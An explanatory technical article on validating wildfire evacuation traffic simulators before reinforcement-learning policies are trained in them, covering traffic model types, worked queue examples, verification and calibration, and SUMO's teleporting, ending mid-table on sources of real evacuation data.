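# Validating Wildfire Evacuation Traffic Simulators Before Training Policies in Them

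## What an evacuation simulator computes, and what a trained policy decides

A wildfire evacuation simulator is a computer program that predicts how people will leave the path of a fire, usually by car and often at short notice. It computes who gets out and when, based on the fire's arrival, people's departure times and the traffic they form on the roads. Emergency planners use simulators to estimate how long a town needs to evacuate and to compare ways of evacuating it. Researchers have also begun to use them to train algorithms, which try out evacuation measures thousands of times and keep the ones that score well.

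Researchers work in simulation because nobody can set a wildfire to test whether a new order of departure works better than the old one. *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas* (Chen, Shafi and Chen, 2020) also cites the rarity of evacuations and the lack of traffic data from them. Most of the evacuations on record are small. *An open multi-physics framework for modelling wildland-urban interface fire evacuations* (Ronchi, Gwynne and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of 547 wildfire evacuations in Canada between 1980 and 2007, which moved a little over 200,000 people, an average of about 370 per evacuation. In 2016, a single fire at Fort McMurray, Alberta, forced out about 88,000. Mistakes can also cost lives. *Evacuation Simulation under Threat of Wildfire* (Beyki, Santiago and colleagues, 2023) reviews an analysis of Portugal's 2017 fires, which found that about 65 percent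 of the victims had fled without orders or information from the authorities and died on the way.

### Fire, departures and traffic

Most simulators keep the fire, the people and the traffic in separate models, known as layers, and pass results between them. Ronchi, Gwynne and colleagues describe this architecture in detail.

The fire layer uses vegetation, slope and weather to calculate when the fire will reach each patch of ground. These arrival times are less exact than they look on a map. The three operational fire models reviewed in the 2019 framework predict the speed of spread with an error of around 40 percent.

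The departure layer turns a population into a departure curve, the cumulative share of vehicles that have set off by each time. The curve has to account for the time people take to hear the warning, decide, pack and walk to the car. Chen and colleagues use an S-shaped curve and make it steeper when the warning comes late and all at once. Observed departure curves are scarce. For the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025, *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) estimates departures from the drop in the number of people in each map tile below its usual level. This shows when people left a tile but not which road they took.

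The traffic layer puts the departing vehicles on a road network and moves them toward an exit, either individually or as a flow. Every road and junction has a capacity, the largest flow it can sustain, in vehicles per hour. When vehicles arrive faster than that, a queue forms.

Fire, traffic and evacuees' decisions all affect one another. Smoke makes people leave sooner, which fills the roads sooner. Fire can close a road and force the traffic on it to turn around. Congestion can delay fire engines, which lets the fire spread further. Few simulators model all of these effects. Zhao and Wong (2021), in *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations*, model a hypothetical fire above Berkeley, California, as an ellipse fitted to the 1991 Oakland Hills fire. In their model, the fire can make households leave early, but traffic doesn't affect how the fire spreads.

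The layers are combined by comparing two times, a method fire engineers first used for buildings. Available safe egress time is how long people have before conditions become unsurvivable. Required safe egress time is how long they need to reach safety. An evacuation is safe when the available time exceeds the required time, with some margin. The 2019 framework breaks the required time into eight parts: detecting the fire, the fire service's assessment, its attempt at control, notifying the public, preparation, the walk to the car, the drive, and admission to a place of refuge. The first four are over by the time a resident hears the warning. FPE Extra, a fire-protection engineering publication, calls an evacuation "dire" when the two times converge or the required time is longer.

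One pair of numbers for a whole town can miss a family that leaves its street early but meets the fire farther down the road. *WiSE 2.0* (Chalgham, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a planning platform from the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore checks every vehicle on every stretch of its route. A vehicle counts as safe only if it clears each stretch before the fire gets there, and the platform's main result is the share of safe vehicles. Clearance time ordinarily means the time from the start of the evacuation until the last evacuating vehicle is out of danger, but WiSE 2.0 counts only the vehicles that got out safely. A plan under which the fire overruns the last hundred cars would then show a shorter clearance time than a plan under which those cars escape late.

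### A town with one exit

In an invented example, a small town has 9,000 vehicles and one road out, which can carry 1,500 vehicles an hour. After the evacuation order, 3,000 vehicles set off each hour, at an even rate, for three hours. The drive from home to the exit is short enough to ignore.

| Hours after the order | Vehicles that have set off | Vehicles through the exit | Vehicles in the queue |
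|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

For three hours, arrivals exceed departures by 1,500 vehicles an hour, so the queue grows to 4,500. It then drains at 1,500 an hour for three more hours, for a total clearance time of 6 hours.

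The same figures give the delay. The *n*th vehicle sets off at *n*/3,000 hours and passes the exit at *n*/1,500 hours, so it waits *n*/3,000 hours. Waits range from almost zero for the first vehicle to three hours for the last, with a mean of 1.5 hours. The total delay is the area of the triangle between the departure and exit curves, 13,500 vehicle-hours, and dividing it by 9,000 vehicles gives the same mean. Chen and colleagues score their simulated evacuations by this area.

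If the fire cuts the exit road four hours after the order, 6,000 vehicles will have got through by then and 3,000 will still be queued. The last driver to escape left home at hour 2. Everyone who left later is trapped, even though the road stayed open for another two hours.

The four-hour forecast is uncertain. If the fire runs 40 percent faster than forecast, it reaches the road after about 2 hours 50 minutes, and fewer than 4,300 vehicles get out. If it runs 40 percent slower, it arrives after 6 hours 40 minutes, and everybody gets out. Errors of this size are usual for an operational fire model, so the same forecast is consistent with half the town failing to get out and with everyone escaping.

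### What a policy can decide

A policy is a rule that sets evacuation measures. It may be fixed in advance, like a printed plan, or it may respond to conditions as they develop.

The simplest thing a trained policy controls is the timing of the evacuation order. Each hour of earlier warning lets another 1,500 vehicles through the exit before the fire arrives. Planners sometimes tie the order to a trigger buffer, a line on the map around the community, and issue it when the fire crosses that line.

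A policy can also decide which zones leave first. Suppose the invented town has three zones of 3,000 vehicles each, and the zone nearest the fire leaves in the first hour, the next in the second and the farthest in the third. Clearance still takes 6 hours and the mean delay is still 1.5 hours. But the last car from the zone nearest the fire is through the exit by hour 2, compared with hour 6 under a general order.

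Contraflow, the use of inbound lanes for outbound traffic, can increase the capacity of the exit. If it doubles that capacity to 3,000 vehicles an hour, no queue forms and the town empties in three hours. Reversing lanes on some other road leaves the clearance time at six hours.

Traffic signals decide which stream of traffic gets through a junction, and so which neighborhood waits. Route advice matters where there is more than one way out. If the town had a second exit that passed 500 vehicles an hour, clearance would fall to 4.5 hours, provided the advice sent a quarter of the vehicles that way. Refuge sites, such as a large parking lot or a mown field, are for people who can't get out. In the example, a site on the town side of the exit with space for 3,000 vehicles would hold everyone the fire cut off, assuming they could reach it and it was safe to stay there.

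### Comparing plans, optimizing and training

The oldest use of a simulator is to run a few plans that people have drawn up and compare the results. Zhao and Wong did this for 7,438 households in the Berkeley hills. They set the number of cars per household from surveys of evacuees from earlier California fires, assumed the departure times, and then tested one change at a time. Releasing four zones in sequence at a suitable interval cut exposure, the number of vehicles that the fire front reached, by more than 90 percent, but slightly lengthened the evacuation. Contraflow on a few short stretches roughly halved exposure but did not shorten the evacuation. Limiting each household to one vehicle cut exposure by over 50 percent and evacuation time by about 30 percent. The best plan therefore depends on the measure, and an agency that ranked these options by evacuation time alone would reject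 phased release, which reduced exposure the most.

Optimization automates the search for a good plan. The planner states an objective, such as the smallest mean evacuation time, and an algorithm proposes plans, scores each one and uses the scores to propose better ones. *Optimizing an Agent-Based Traffic Evacuation Model Using Genetic Algorithms* (Durak, Durak and colleagues, 2015) uses an algorithm that keeps the best plans from each round and combines them to form the next. *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (2023) searches over routes and departure schedules together. Automating the search is appealing because there are so many possible plans. Ten zones can leave in more than 3.6 million different orders, even before the time between departures is varied.

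Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, here inside a simulator, using a numerical reward. At each step the policy receives information such as the length of the queue and the distance of the fire, then selects an action, such as ordering the next zone to evacuate or waiting. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward. Over many complete runs, called episodes, the algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to higher total reward. The result can be a rule that responds to conditions as they change, whereas the optimizers above usually produce a fixed plan.

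Raei, Safarzadeh and Wang (2026), in *Congestion-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Wildfire Evacuation Routing*, trained such a policy for Lytton, the village in British Columbia that burned in 2021. A separate learner at each of the road map's 492 nodes decided which neighboring node to send a car to next. The reward was 100 points for reaching an exit, with penalties of 200 for entering the fire zone, 1 for every step, and 40 or 80 for taking a road already in use. After 3,000 episodes of training, they routed 42 vehicles, one for each residential parcel. The busiest road carried 10 of them, compared with 38 when every car took the shortest path that avoided the fire. The average trip was 7.4 percent longer than with shortest-path routing.

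This result is limited in two ways. Congestion here means the number of vehicles that use a road, regardless of when they use it, and a road like the one out of the invented town could carry 38 vehicles in a minute and a half. The gain also comes largely from a penalty on busy roads that Raei and colleagues set by hand and apply after training. With the penalty set to zero, congestion returned to about the level of the shortest fire-free paths.

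One practical reason for such simplicity is computing time. Chen and colleagues needed between 15 minutes and an hour to simulate about ten hours of traffic in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every car individually. Running 3,000 such episodes one after another would take between one and four months. *JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) describes the speed of existing wildfire simulators as a severe limit on reinforcement learning, and introduces a fire simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster for training firefighting policies. Faster hardware and parallel runs help, but for now the computing time encourages training in simulators that leave a lot out.

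The reward needs as much thought as the simulator. *GREAT-EER* (2026), a system that learns evacuation routes, uses the number of people evacuated as its reward, but gives zero reward if a vehicle exceeds its permitted travel time, to discourage risky routes. In every such scheme, the algorithm learns only from the simulator's output. Comparing ten plans relies on ten of the simulator's predictions, while training relies on many thousands, many of them about actions never taken in a real evacuation.

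### Verification, calibration and validation

Whether those predictions deserve trust is a matter for three separate checks, and people often run the words together.

Verification checks that a program correctly implements its equations and rules. It needs no data from any fire. *The verification of wildland–urban interface fire evacuation models* (Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues, 2023) provides small test cases with expected results for this purpose. The invented town could serve as another such test. Given its 9,000 vehicles, three hours and 1,500 vehicles an hour, a program must return 6 hours, 4,500 vehicles and 1.5 hours. If it returns a clearance time of 5.4 hours, it has probably lost a tenth of the vehicles.

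Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed data. Suppose the town actually evacuates, and the last car gets out after 7.5 hours. The modeler lowers the exit's capacity in the program from 1,500 to 1,200 vehicles an hour so that it also returns 7.5 hours.

Validation means testing the model, for a stated use, against observations that were not used to fit it. Some years later, a second fire comes. The same number of cars leave over the same three hours, and the town clears in 6 hours, although the verified and calibrated model had predicted 7.5. The prediction was wrong because a crash had closed the exit for an hour and a half during the first evacuation, which made the road's capacity seem lower than its actual 1,500 cars an hour. A single clearance time was not enough to distinguish a slow road from a temporarily blocked one.

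The reverse can also happen. Suppose a programming error drops every fifth vehicle, so that only 7,200 enter the network, and the modeler wants to match a recorded clearance time of 6 hours. Setting the capacity to 1,200 vehicles per hour matches it exactly, even though both the code and the capacity are wrong. Verification should therefore come first. It is also the most achievable of the three, and Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues limited their protocol to it because validation data are so scarce.

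The definition includes "for a stated use" because a traffic model may predict the morning commute well and still be wrong in an evacuation. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction During Wildfire* (2026) cites measurements from California's 2020 Glass Fire, where both speeds and road capacity fell during the evacuation. Validating a model against commuter traffic would not have revealed these drops.

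Passing a test on a real evacuation supports using a model only for the kind of prediction tested. Suppose the town's model, with its capacity corrected, predicts the clearance time of a third fire to within a few minutes. That is good evidence for using it to decide how early to order an evacuation, but no evidence about which streets will be full of stationary cars when the fire arrives, because the model's queue takes up no road space. Zhao and Wong allow 26 feet of road for each ordinary car in a jam. At that spacing, the town's 4,500 waiting vehicles would fill 22 miles of a single lane, back through the junctions and up the side streets, where they would also block people trying to leave by another way or reach a refuge. Whether a simulator can predict where that queue will be depends on how it represents traffic.

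## Agent-based and macroscopic traffic models, and checks on their code

Traffic models differ in what they track. A microscopic model moves every car separately, second by second. A macroscopic model treats traffic as a fluid and computes only its density and speed on each stretch of road. Mesoscopic models fall in between, and many count the cars on each road and in the queue at its end without computing each car's position. The choice of model determines whether a simulated queue takes up space on the road and can therefore block a junction.

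### Following the car ahead

SUMO, the simulator that Chen and colleagues used for their Paradise study, computes a new speed for every car at every time step, by default once a second, based mainly on the car ahead. Its default rule comes from work that Stefan Krauss published in the late 1990s. In *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, Erdmann and Wagner (2025) derive the rule from a principle similar to one taught in driving schools, that drivers should go slowly enough to stop behind the car in front even if it brakes to a standstill.

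Let v be the speed of the following car, V the speed of the leader and g the gap between them. Both cars brake at the same rate b, and the follower keeps a minimum time gap τ (tau), which leaves room to react. The condition is then:

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2b) + g

The left side is the distance the follower covers before it stops, first at a constant speed and then braking. The right side is the room it has, which is the leader's braking distance plus the gap. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

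v_safe = −bτ + √((bτ)² + V² + 2bg)

SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* gives 4.5 meters per second squared as the default braking rate for passenger cars. With that rate and a time gap of one second, a car 20 meters behind a leader traveling at 10 meters per second can drive at up to 12.8 meters per second. If the leader is standing still, the limit drops to 9.7.

At each step, the car takes the lowest of its safe speed, its maximum speed, and the speed it can reach by accelerating for one step. The program then subtracts a small random amount to represent imperfect driving and moves the car forward.

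In this model, a road's capacity follows from the driver parameters and is not entered directly. When two cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel and the gap settles at vτ. At 30 miles an hour, with a time gap τ of one second and 26 feet of road for each stationary car, one car passes every 1.6 seconds, or about 2,260 an hour. To get the invented town's 1,500 an hour, the modeler has to raise τ to 1.8 seconds. Erdmann and Wagner point out that most of the rule's seven parameters have a physical meaning and could in principle be measured, but that for calibration it may be better to treat them as "fudge parameters".

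According to Erdmann and Wagner, the speed rule takes about a third of SUMO's computing time, and junctions and lane changes take the rest. Cars change lanes to overtake or to get into position for a turn, but in heavy evacuation traffic they often can't because the next lane has no gap. Junctions and lane changes matter more in an evacuation than on an open highway, since Chen and colleagues traced most of their simulated bottlenecks to crossroads along the main roads.

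Chen and colleagues tried two assumptions about how drivers choose routes. In one, every driver takes the shortest path to the nearest exit and never reroutes. In the other, cars periodically recompute the fastest path from travel times averaged over the last five updates, so that drivers don't all switch to a road that is only briefly clear. Real drivers probably fall between the two, since rerouting depends on live traffic information and a fire can take down the phone network. The effect of rerouting also depends on the town. Paradise's roads branch like a tree, so rerouting there mostly spreads cars among the exits and offers few alternative ways to reach any one of them.

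All this requires data on how lanes connect at each junction, who has right of way, how the signals are timed, and where every car starts and ends its trip. Chen and colleagues took their roads from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and had to correct flaws such as wrong lane counts and misplaced stop signs. One way they looked for errors was to run test traffic through the network and check for unexplained jams, which catches errors that hold traffic up more readily than errors that let too much through. They had no record of where the cars had been parked, so they spread 23,635 of them along the residential and service roads, arbitrarily making the density four times higher near parking areas. They reported that other ratios did not change their conclusions.

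### Point queues and spatial queues

Queue models need much less. In a point queue, each road has a travel time and an exit capacity. A car spends the travel time on the road and then joins a queue at the far end, which releases cars at the rate the exit allows. The queue takes up no road space, so any number of cars can wait in it.

A spatial queue is a point queue with a limit on how many cars each road can hold. A mile of single lane holds about 200 cars at 26 feet each. When a road is full, no car can enter until another leaves, so cars wait on the road behind, which may also fill up. This is called spillback. If the full roads form a loop, for instance around a town block, the cars on each road are waiting for space on the next and none can move. A point queue can't produce this gridlock.

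Both kinds of queue take little compute to run, because the program does work only when a car enters or leaves a road. *Integrating Traffic Network Analysis and Communication Network Analysis at a Regional Scale*, a report from the University of California's transportation institute (UC ITS), uses a spatial-queue model for Paradise and the coastal community of Bolinas. It joins the traffic model to a fire model and a simulation of how agencies warn one another and the residents.

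In the invented town with one exit, both queue models give a clearance time of 6 hours, because the exit runs at full capacity until the last car is through. The spatial queue adds only the location of the waiting cars. The models' results start to differ when the queue blocks other traffic.

Suppose the town has the second exit from the earlier example, which passes 500 vehicles an hour, and officials send the eastern neighborhoods' 2,250 vehicles to it. Their route crosses the main street 3.7 miles before the main exit, and that stretch holds 750 cars. The other 6,750 vehicles use the main exit. Departures are spread evenly over three hours, as before, and drivers queuing for the main exit leave no gap at the crossing.

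In the point queue, the line for the main exit has no length, so it never reaches the crossing, and both exits finish after 4.5 hours. In the spatial queue, the line grows by 750 cars an hour and reaches the crossing one hour after the order. By then 750 eastern cars have crossed. The other 1,500 wait until the last car bound for the main exit has passed the crossing, at hour 4, and then need three more hours to get through the second exit.

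| Hours after the order | Vehicles out, main exit only | Vehicles out with second exit, point queue | Vehicles out with second exit, spatial queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,750 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 5,250 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| 7 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The second exit cuts clearance time from 6 hours to 4.5 in the point queue model but raises it to 7 in the spatial queue model, so an agency choosing between the two plans on clearance time would choose differently depending on the model. Even in the spatial queue model, the second exit gets more people out if the fire arrives within five and a half hours.

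The result depends heavily on the assumption about the crossing. If drivers in the queue keep the crossing clear, the eastern cars get across freely and the result returns to 4.5 hours. A queue model doesn't represent that choice, so the modeler has to make it. A microscopic model at least represents the junction, although its right-of-way rules are also assumptions.

### Traffic as a fluid

Macroscopic models start from conservation of vehicles: the number of cars on a stretch of road changes only by the number that enter minus the number that leave. If k is the density in vehicles per kilometer and q the flow in vehicles per hour, this becomes

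∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0

where x is the position along the road and t is time. Flow is density times speed, q = kv, so the model needs one more relation, which gives the speed at each density. In the version of the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model (a standard from the 1950s) that Intini, Wahlqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the impact of wildfire smoke on driving speed*, use, it is a straight line:

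v = v_f (1 − k/k_j)

Here v_f is the speed on an empty road and k_j is the jam density, at which traffic stops. Adding cars raises the flow until the density reaches k_j/2. Beyond that, each extra car slows the others so much that the flow drops. The maximum flow, k_j v_f/4, is the road's capacity, and it occurs when traffic moves at v_f/2.

A straight speed-density line fits poorly because its free speed and capacity also determine its jam density. Intini, Wahlqvist and colleagues used a free speed of 72.4 kilometers an hour and a capacity of 1,300 vehicles an hour per lane, typical of a minor two-lane highway. With those values, the line gives a jam density of 72 cars per kilometer, or about 14 meters for each stationary car, compared with the 26 feet (7.9 meters) that Zhao and Wong allow. If a crash closes such a road while 1,000 cars an hour are arriving, the end of the queue moves back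 at about 19 kilometers an hour in the model, compared with about 9 if each car takes up 7.9 meters. A modeler who fits the free speed and capacity correctly therefore gets spillback in about half the time it should take. The Van Aerde model, which Intini and colleagues also used, avoids this problem with separate values for free speed, speed at capacity, capacity and jam density.

New effects are easy to add in the fluid approach because one coefficient can change a whole road. Intini, Wahlqvist and colleagues took driving speeds from a virtual-reality experiment with simulated smoke and reduced the free speed, v_f, to match. Light smoke cut it by about 35 percent and very dense smoke by about 70 percent. In the straight-line model, capacity drops by the same share, but this is an assumption, because the experiment measured how fast people drive in smoke, not how many cars a smoky road can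 carry.

Conservation requires that as many cars leave a junction as arrive, but it doesn't determine which road's cars go first. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (Bertozzi, 2026) adds a rule that divides the flow at each junction so as to maximize the total across the network. The paper applies this rule to the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, where 102 people died on a peninsula that depends on a single two-lane highway. A traffic officer could sensibly aim to maximize flow, but drivers who push into a junction and block it reduce the flow. A clearance time computed with such a rule is therefore better read as what well-run junctions could achieve.

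WUI-NITY is the best-known macroscopic platform built for wildfires. It is free to use and named after the wildland-urban interface, the zone where houses meet vegetation. *Evacuation modelling for bushfire* reports that WUI-NITY's developers chose simple models for every layer so that a planner with limited computing power could run them, possibly during a fire. The traffic layer computes each car's speed from the traffic density on its road, and does not model overtaking or traffic signals.

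| Model | What it tracks | Spillback and gridlock | Data needed, beyond a road map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic | Every car, every second | Both | Lane connections, signals, driver parameters, each car's trip |
| Point queue | Cars waiting at the end of each road | Neither | Travel time and capacity of each road |
| Spatial queue | The same, with a limit on cars per road | Both, between whole roads | Also the length and lanes of each road |
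| Macroscopic | Density and speed on each stretch | Spillback, if full roads refuse cars; gridlock depends on the junction rule | Free speed and jam density, or capacity |

### What "agent-based" means

Researchers often call an evacuation simulator agent-based because it moves individual vehicles. The term can also mean that each simulated person or household decides what to do based on its own circumstances. A simulator can have either property without the other.

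Chen and colleagues' model of Paradise tracks every car to the meter, but its drivers don't decide whether or when to leave. The model draws each car's departure time at random from a curve. WUI-NITY treats traffic as a fluid but represents households individually. It takes population counts for each square kilometer, moves people toward the roads, and groups them into households of one to five. Each household responds after its own delay, then walks to its car at 0.7 to 1 meter per second and enters the traffic model. A macroscopic traffic model can therefore use individual departure times, although WUI-NITY, too, normally draws the delay at random.

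*Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) models people in much more detail but simplifies traffic much further. Each simulated resident has a persona and plans at three levels: the decision to leave, the route and the next step. As smoke approaches, a cautious resident heads for a familiar park, while one who tolerates risk stays until the danger is unmistakable. Other traffic consists of moving obstacles on a grid that force detours. The model may help researchers study why people leave late, but it provides no basis for estimating how long a road takes to clear.

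Whether the traffic model or the behavior model matters more depends on the policy under study. A lane reversal mainly affects the road, so the traffic model has to be good. An earlier evacuation order works only through how people respond to it, so a detailed car-following model can't make up for a crude model of that response.

### When people set off

The simplest way to generate departures is to assume a curve for departure times. Chen and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail on the late side, with its mean at three hours. They had no departure records to fit, so they varied the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.5 hours to cover everything from a sudden alarm to a gradual warning. With their 23,635 vehicles, the peak is about 47,000 departures an hour at the smallest standard deviation and 7,000 at the largest. A result that holds in only part of that range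 depends on the standard deviation, which nobody has measured.

Another method is to estimate departures from surveys of people who have been through an evacuation. Intini, Ronchi and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic modeling for wildland-urban interface fire evacuation*, review how modelers do this. The usual tool is a logit model, a regression that gives the probability that a household leaves:

P(leave) = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

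U is a weighted sum of factors such as past experience of evacuation, fear of looting, and whether the order is mandatory. The survey data determine the weights. In the common version, the model predicts only the total number of people who leave, and an assumed S-curve spreads their departures over time.

A better version repeats the choice at short intervals. Suppose that each household still at home has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any half hour before the order, and a 50 percent chance afterward. Of 1,000 households, 100 leave in the first half hour and 90 in the second. If the order comes after an hour, 405 leave in the next half hour, then about 200, then about 100. The total number of departures rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The model now produces the S-curve itself, and issuing the order half an hour earlier shifts the curve.

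The weights are harder to obtain because surveys of wildfire evacuees are scarce, so modelers borrow from hurricane studies. Intini, Ronchi and colleagues warn that the timing may not apply to wildfires. One hurricane evacuation lasted four days, and some households waited more than 24 hours between deciding to leave and leaving, while a town may have an hour or two to escape a wildfire.

Departures can also start from an event, such as an order or the arrival of the fire. In WUI-NITY, the user sets the share of residents who will leave and a distribution of delays after the warning. The distribution is usually log-normal, with most households responding fairly soon and a few taking very long. Some people leave before the warning, and others leave from outside the warned area, which planners call shadow evacuation. In Zhao and Wong's Berkeley model, the fire itself is also a trigger.

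The choice between these methods affects what a policy can learn. If the departure curve is fixed to the clock, an earlier order has no effect in the simulator, and an algorithm can't learn when to issue one. If delays run from the order, every minute of earlier warning brings every departure forward by a minute, which is optimistic because people who can't yet see smoke may take longer to act. Only a model in which the probability of leaving depends on both the order and the visible fire can represent this slower response, and it needs the most data.

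None of these methods accounts for the trips people make before they flee, such as parents fetching children from school or relatives collecting those who can't drive. According to *Evacuation modelling for bushfire*, WUI-NITY assumes that everyone is at home when the fire starts and that households leave together. This may be close to the truth for a fire at night. For a fire on a weekday morning, Intini, Ronchi and colleagues recommend activity-based models, which follow people through the whole chain of trips, because ignoring the intermediate trips can undercount the traffic when time is short.

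### Testing the code

The tests for wildfire simulators derive from tests for ships and buildings. In *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models*, a technical note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues (2013) adapted the International Maritime Organization's tests for passenger ships. In one test, a person walks down a 40-meter corridor at 1 meter per second and should take 40 seconds. Many programs divide the floor into a grid of cells, and a person who crosses the grid at an angle may cover the wrong distance. The note therefore includes a second run with the corridor turned by 45 degrees.

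A tester can work out the answers to ten of the note's 17 tests by hand or read them directly from the input. The other seven check whether crowds behave plausibly, for instance whether a room takes longer to empty when more people are walking the other way. Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues did not call these seven tests validation, because they compare the program with theories of behavior rather than with measurements.

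The 2023 protocol from Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues serves the same purpose for wildfires. It has 24 evacuation tests, 15 of them on traffic, and five more tests for fire spread and trigger buffers. Each test specifies an objective, a small road layout, a scenario, an expected result, a comparison method and the steps for the tester.

For the household layer, one test checks that no more cars enter the roads than there are people to drive them, and another checks that departures follow the response curve the user set. In the traffic layer, the simplest and perhaps most useful test compares the number of vehicles that set off with the number that arrive. It would have caught the programming error that dropped every fifth vehicle in the invented town.

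The protocol's worked example tests route choice. Two roads lead to the same place, one 4 kilometers long with a speed limit of 120 kilometers an hour and the other 2 kilometers long with a limit of 30. A car told to take the fastest route should choose the long road and arrive in 122 seconds, given the program's own speed relation. In WUI-NITY, the car took 123 seconds on the long road and 245 seconds on the short road, where the expected time was 243.

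Five more tests cover the links between layers. They close an exit, fill a refuge, reverse a lane or cut a route to check whether the traffic responds. The trigger-buffer tests use geometry, since the buffer should be close to a circle on flat ground with uniform vegetation and no wind.

WUI-NITY passed most of the tests it could run, and its results in the traffic tests differed from hand calculations by 0 to 8 percent. The differences were largest in heavy congestion, the condition that matters most in an evacuation. At jam density, the program moved cars at 1.08 kilometers an hour, while the hand calculation used 1. Along a jammed road, this small difference in speed added up to 6 percent in one test. An error of a few percent is still small compared with the uncertainty in the fire forecast.

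Five of the 24 features were missing or only indirectly present, including lane changing, acceleration and the loss of a route. *Evacuation modelling for bushfire* describes the platform's routing as able to capture routes lost to fire, but in the 2023 tests a user could represent a lost route only by blocking a destination next to it. This is a serious limitation for a study of road closures, and a reader would not have learned of it from the general description.

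Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for macroscopic models. Most of its tests examine one component at a time, and it sets no pass marks. The group refined the tests by running them on WUI-NITY, which some members had built, so the results demonstrate the method more than they independently test the program. They also built the tests into WUI-NITY's source code so that developers can rerun them automatically on new versions.

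SUMO's history shows why microscopic code needs further tests. An early version computed the safe speed from the continuous braking distance, v²/(2b), but moved its cars in one-second steps. At 13.5 meters per second and the default braking rate, the formula gives a stopping distance of 20.25 meters, but a simulated car that slows by 4.5 meters per second at each step stops in 13.5 meters. The errors for the leading and following cars cancel only if both are traveling at the same speed, so collisions were possible. According to Erdmann and Wagner, the problem was hidden in the earliest version because cars could brake as hard as they needed to in dangerous situations. Collisions appeared when later versions limited the braking rate, and the developers replaced the formulas.

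Verification also needs a written description separate from the code, because comparing code with itself can't reveal errors. For some time SUMO's default rule had no such description. In *krauss model*, a thread on the project's mailing list, a reply to a user states that there was no literature beyond the source code. Erdmann and Wagner's 2025 account gives testers a description to check the code against, though it omits many details.

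### Teleporting

A simulator can pass every test of this kind and still produce behavior that could not happen on a road. In SUMO, two cars turning left from opposite directions may block each other. Real drivers would edge around or wave each other through, but the simulated drivers would wait forever. To prevent this, SUMO removes the car at the head of a line if it has stood still for too long and puts it back farther along its route, which is called teleporting.

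According to SUMO's documentation, when the first car at a junction has moved at less than 0.1 meters per second for 300 seconds (the default), the program tries to place it on the next road of its route. If there is no room, the car leaves the network and travels on invisibly, at the average speed of the roads it would have used, until a space opens up. If none does before the end of its route, the program removes the car. In an evacuation model, such a car could reach safety without driving past whatever was blocking it. Chen and colleagues used the 300-second threshold in their Paradise study.

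SUMO's teleporting passes verification because the code does what its documentation describes. The protocol's count of cars in and cars out might not catch it either, because a teleported car usually does arrive. On real roads, four full streets around a block, each waiting for the next to clear, would stay stuck until somebody intervened. In SUMO, removing one car after five minutes can be enough to get the whole loop moving. A plan that locks up a junction then delays the simulated drivers by a few minutes, when it might prevent real drivers from escaping.

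Users can switch teleporting off, but the documentation acknowledges that SUMO's lane-changing model sometimes leaves two cars blocking each other, each trying to move into the other's lane. Real drivers would resolve this deadlock in seconds, but without teleporting it can hold up a simulated town indefinitely. Teleporting also clears real gridlock too soon, so no setting of its threshold fixes both problems.

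SUMO users have rules of thumb for how much teleporting to accept. In *Teleporting Vehicle*, a mailing-list exchange from 2021, one respondent mentions a limit of 0.1 percent of traffic in large simulations but knows of no studies on the question. *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, another exchange there, gives a limit of 1 in 250 vehicles for a simulation of Berlin.

Limiting teleports to a share of all traffic is a weak safeguard in an evacuation, because one blocked lane can release at most 12 cars an hour by teleporting. In the invented town, a lane that stood still for three hours would produce 36 teleports, or 1 in 250 of the town's 9,000 vehicles. The run would be right at the Berlin limit, even though everyone in that lane had been trapped for half the evacuation. Recording where and when cars teleport would be more informative. That takes some care, because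 SUMO's file of individual vehicle positions omits cars while they are teleporting, but its summary of traffic on each road counts them.

A better test, also from the mailing list, is to change the teleporting threshold and see whether the results change. If clearance time is the same at 300 seconds, at 900 seconds and with teleporting off, teleporting has little effect on it. If clearance time changes, it depends on how long a jam lasts before teleporting breaks it up.

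WUI-NITY's minimum speed raises the same issue in a milder form. At 1.08 kilometers an hour and 7.9 meters per car, a completely jammed lane still passes more than 130 cars an hour, about ten times what teleporting releases. Code checks can confirm that the minimum speed is 1.08 kilometers an hour and the teleporting threshold is 300 seconds, but only records of actual evacuations can show how long traffic stands still when a town tries to leave at once.

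## Traffic records from real evacuations: Fort McMurray 2016 and later fires

Researchers piece together past evacuations from five kinds of record. None of them follows people all the way from the warning to safety.

| Record | What it captures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Road detectors | Vehicles passing a fixed point, often with their speed | Miss vehicles in stop-and-go traffic, stand mostly on highways, count commuters along with evacuees |
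| Phone and vehicle location data | When people left an area, sometimes by which route | Cover only some people; software has to infer which trips were evacuations |
| Surveys | Warnings, reasons, household departure times | Faulty memory, small samples |
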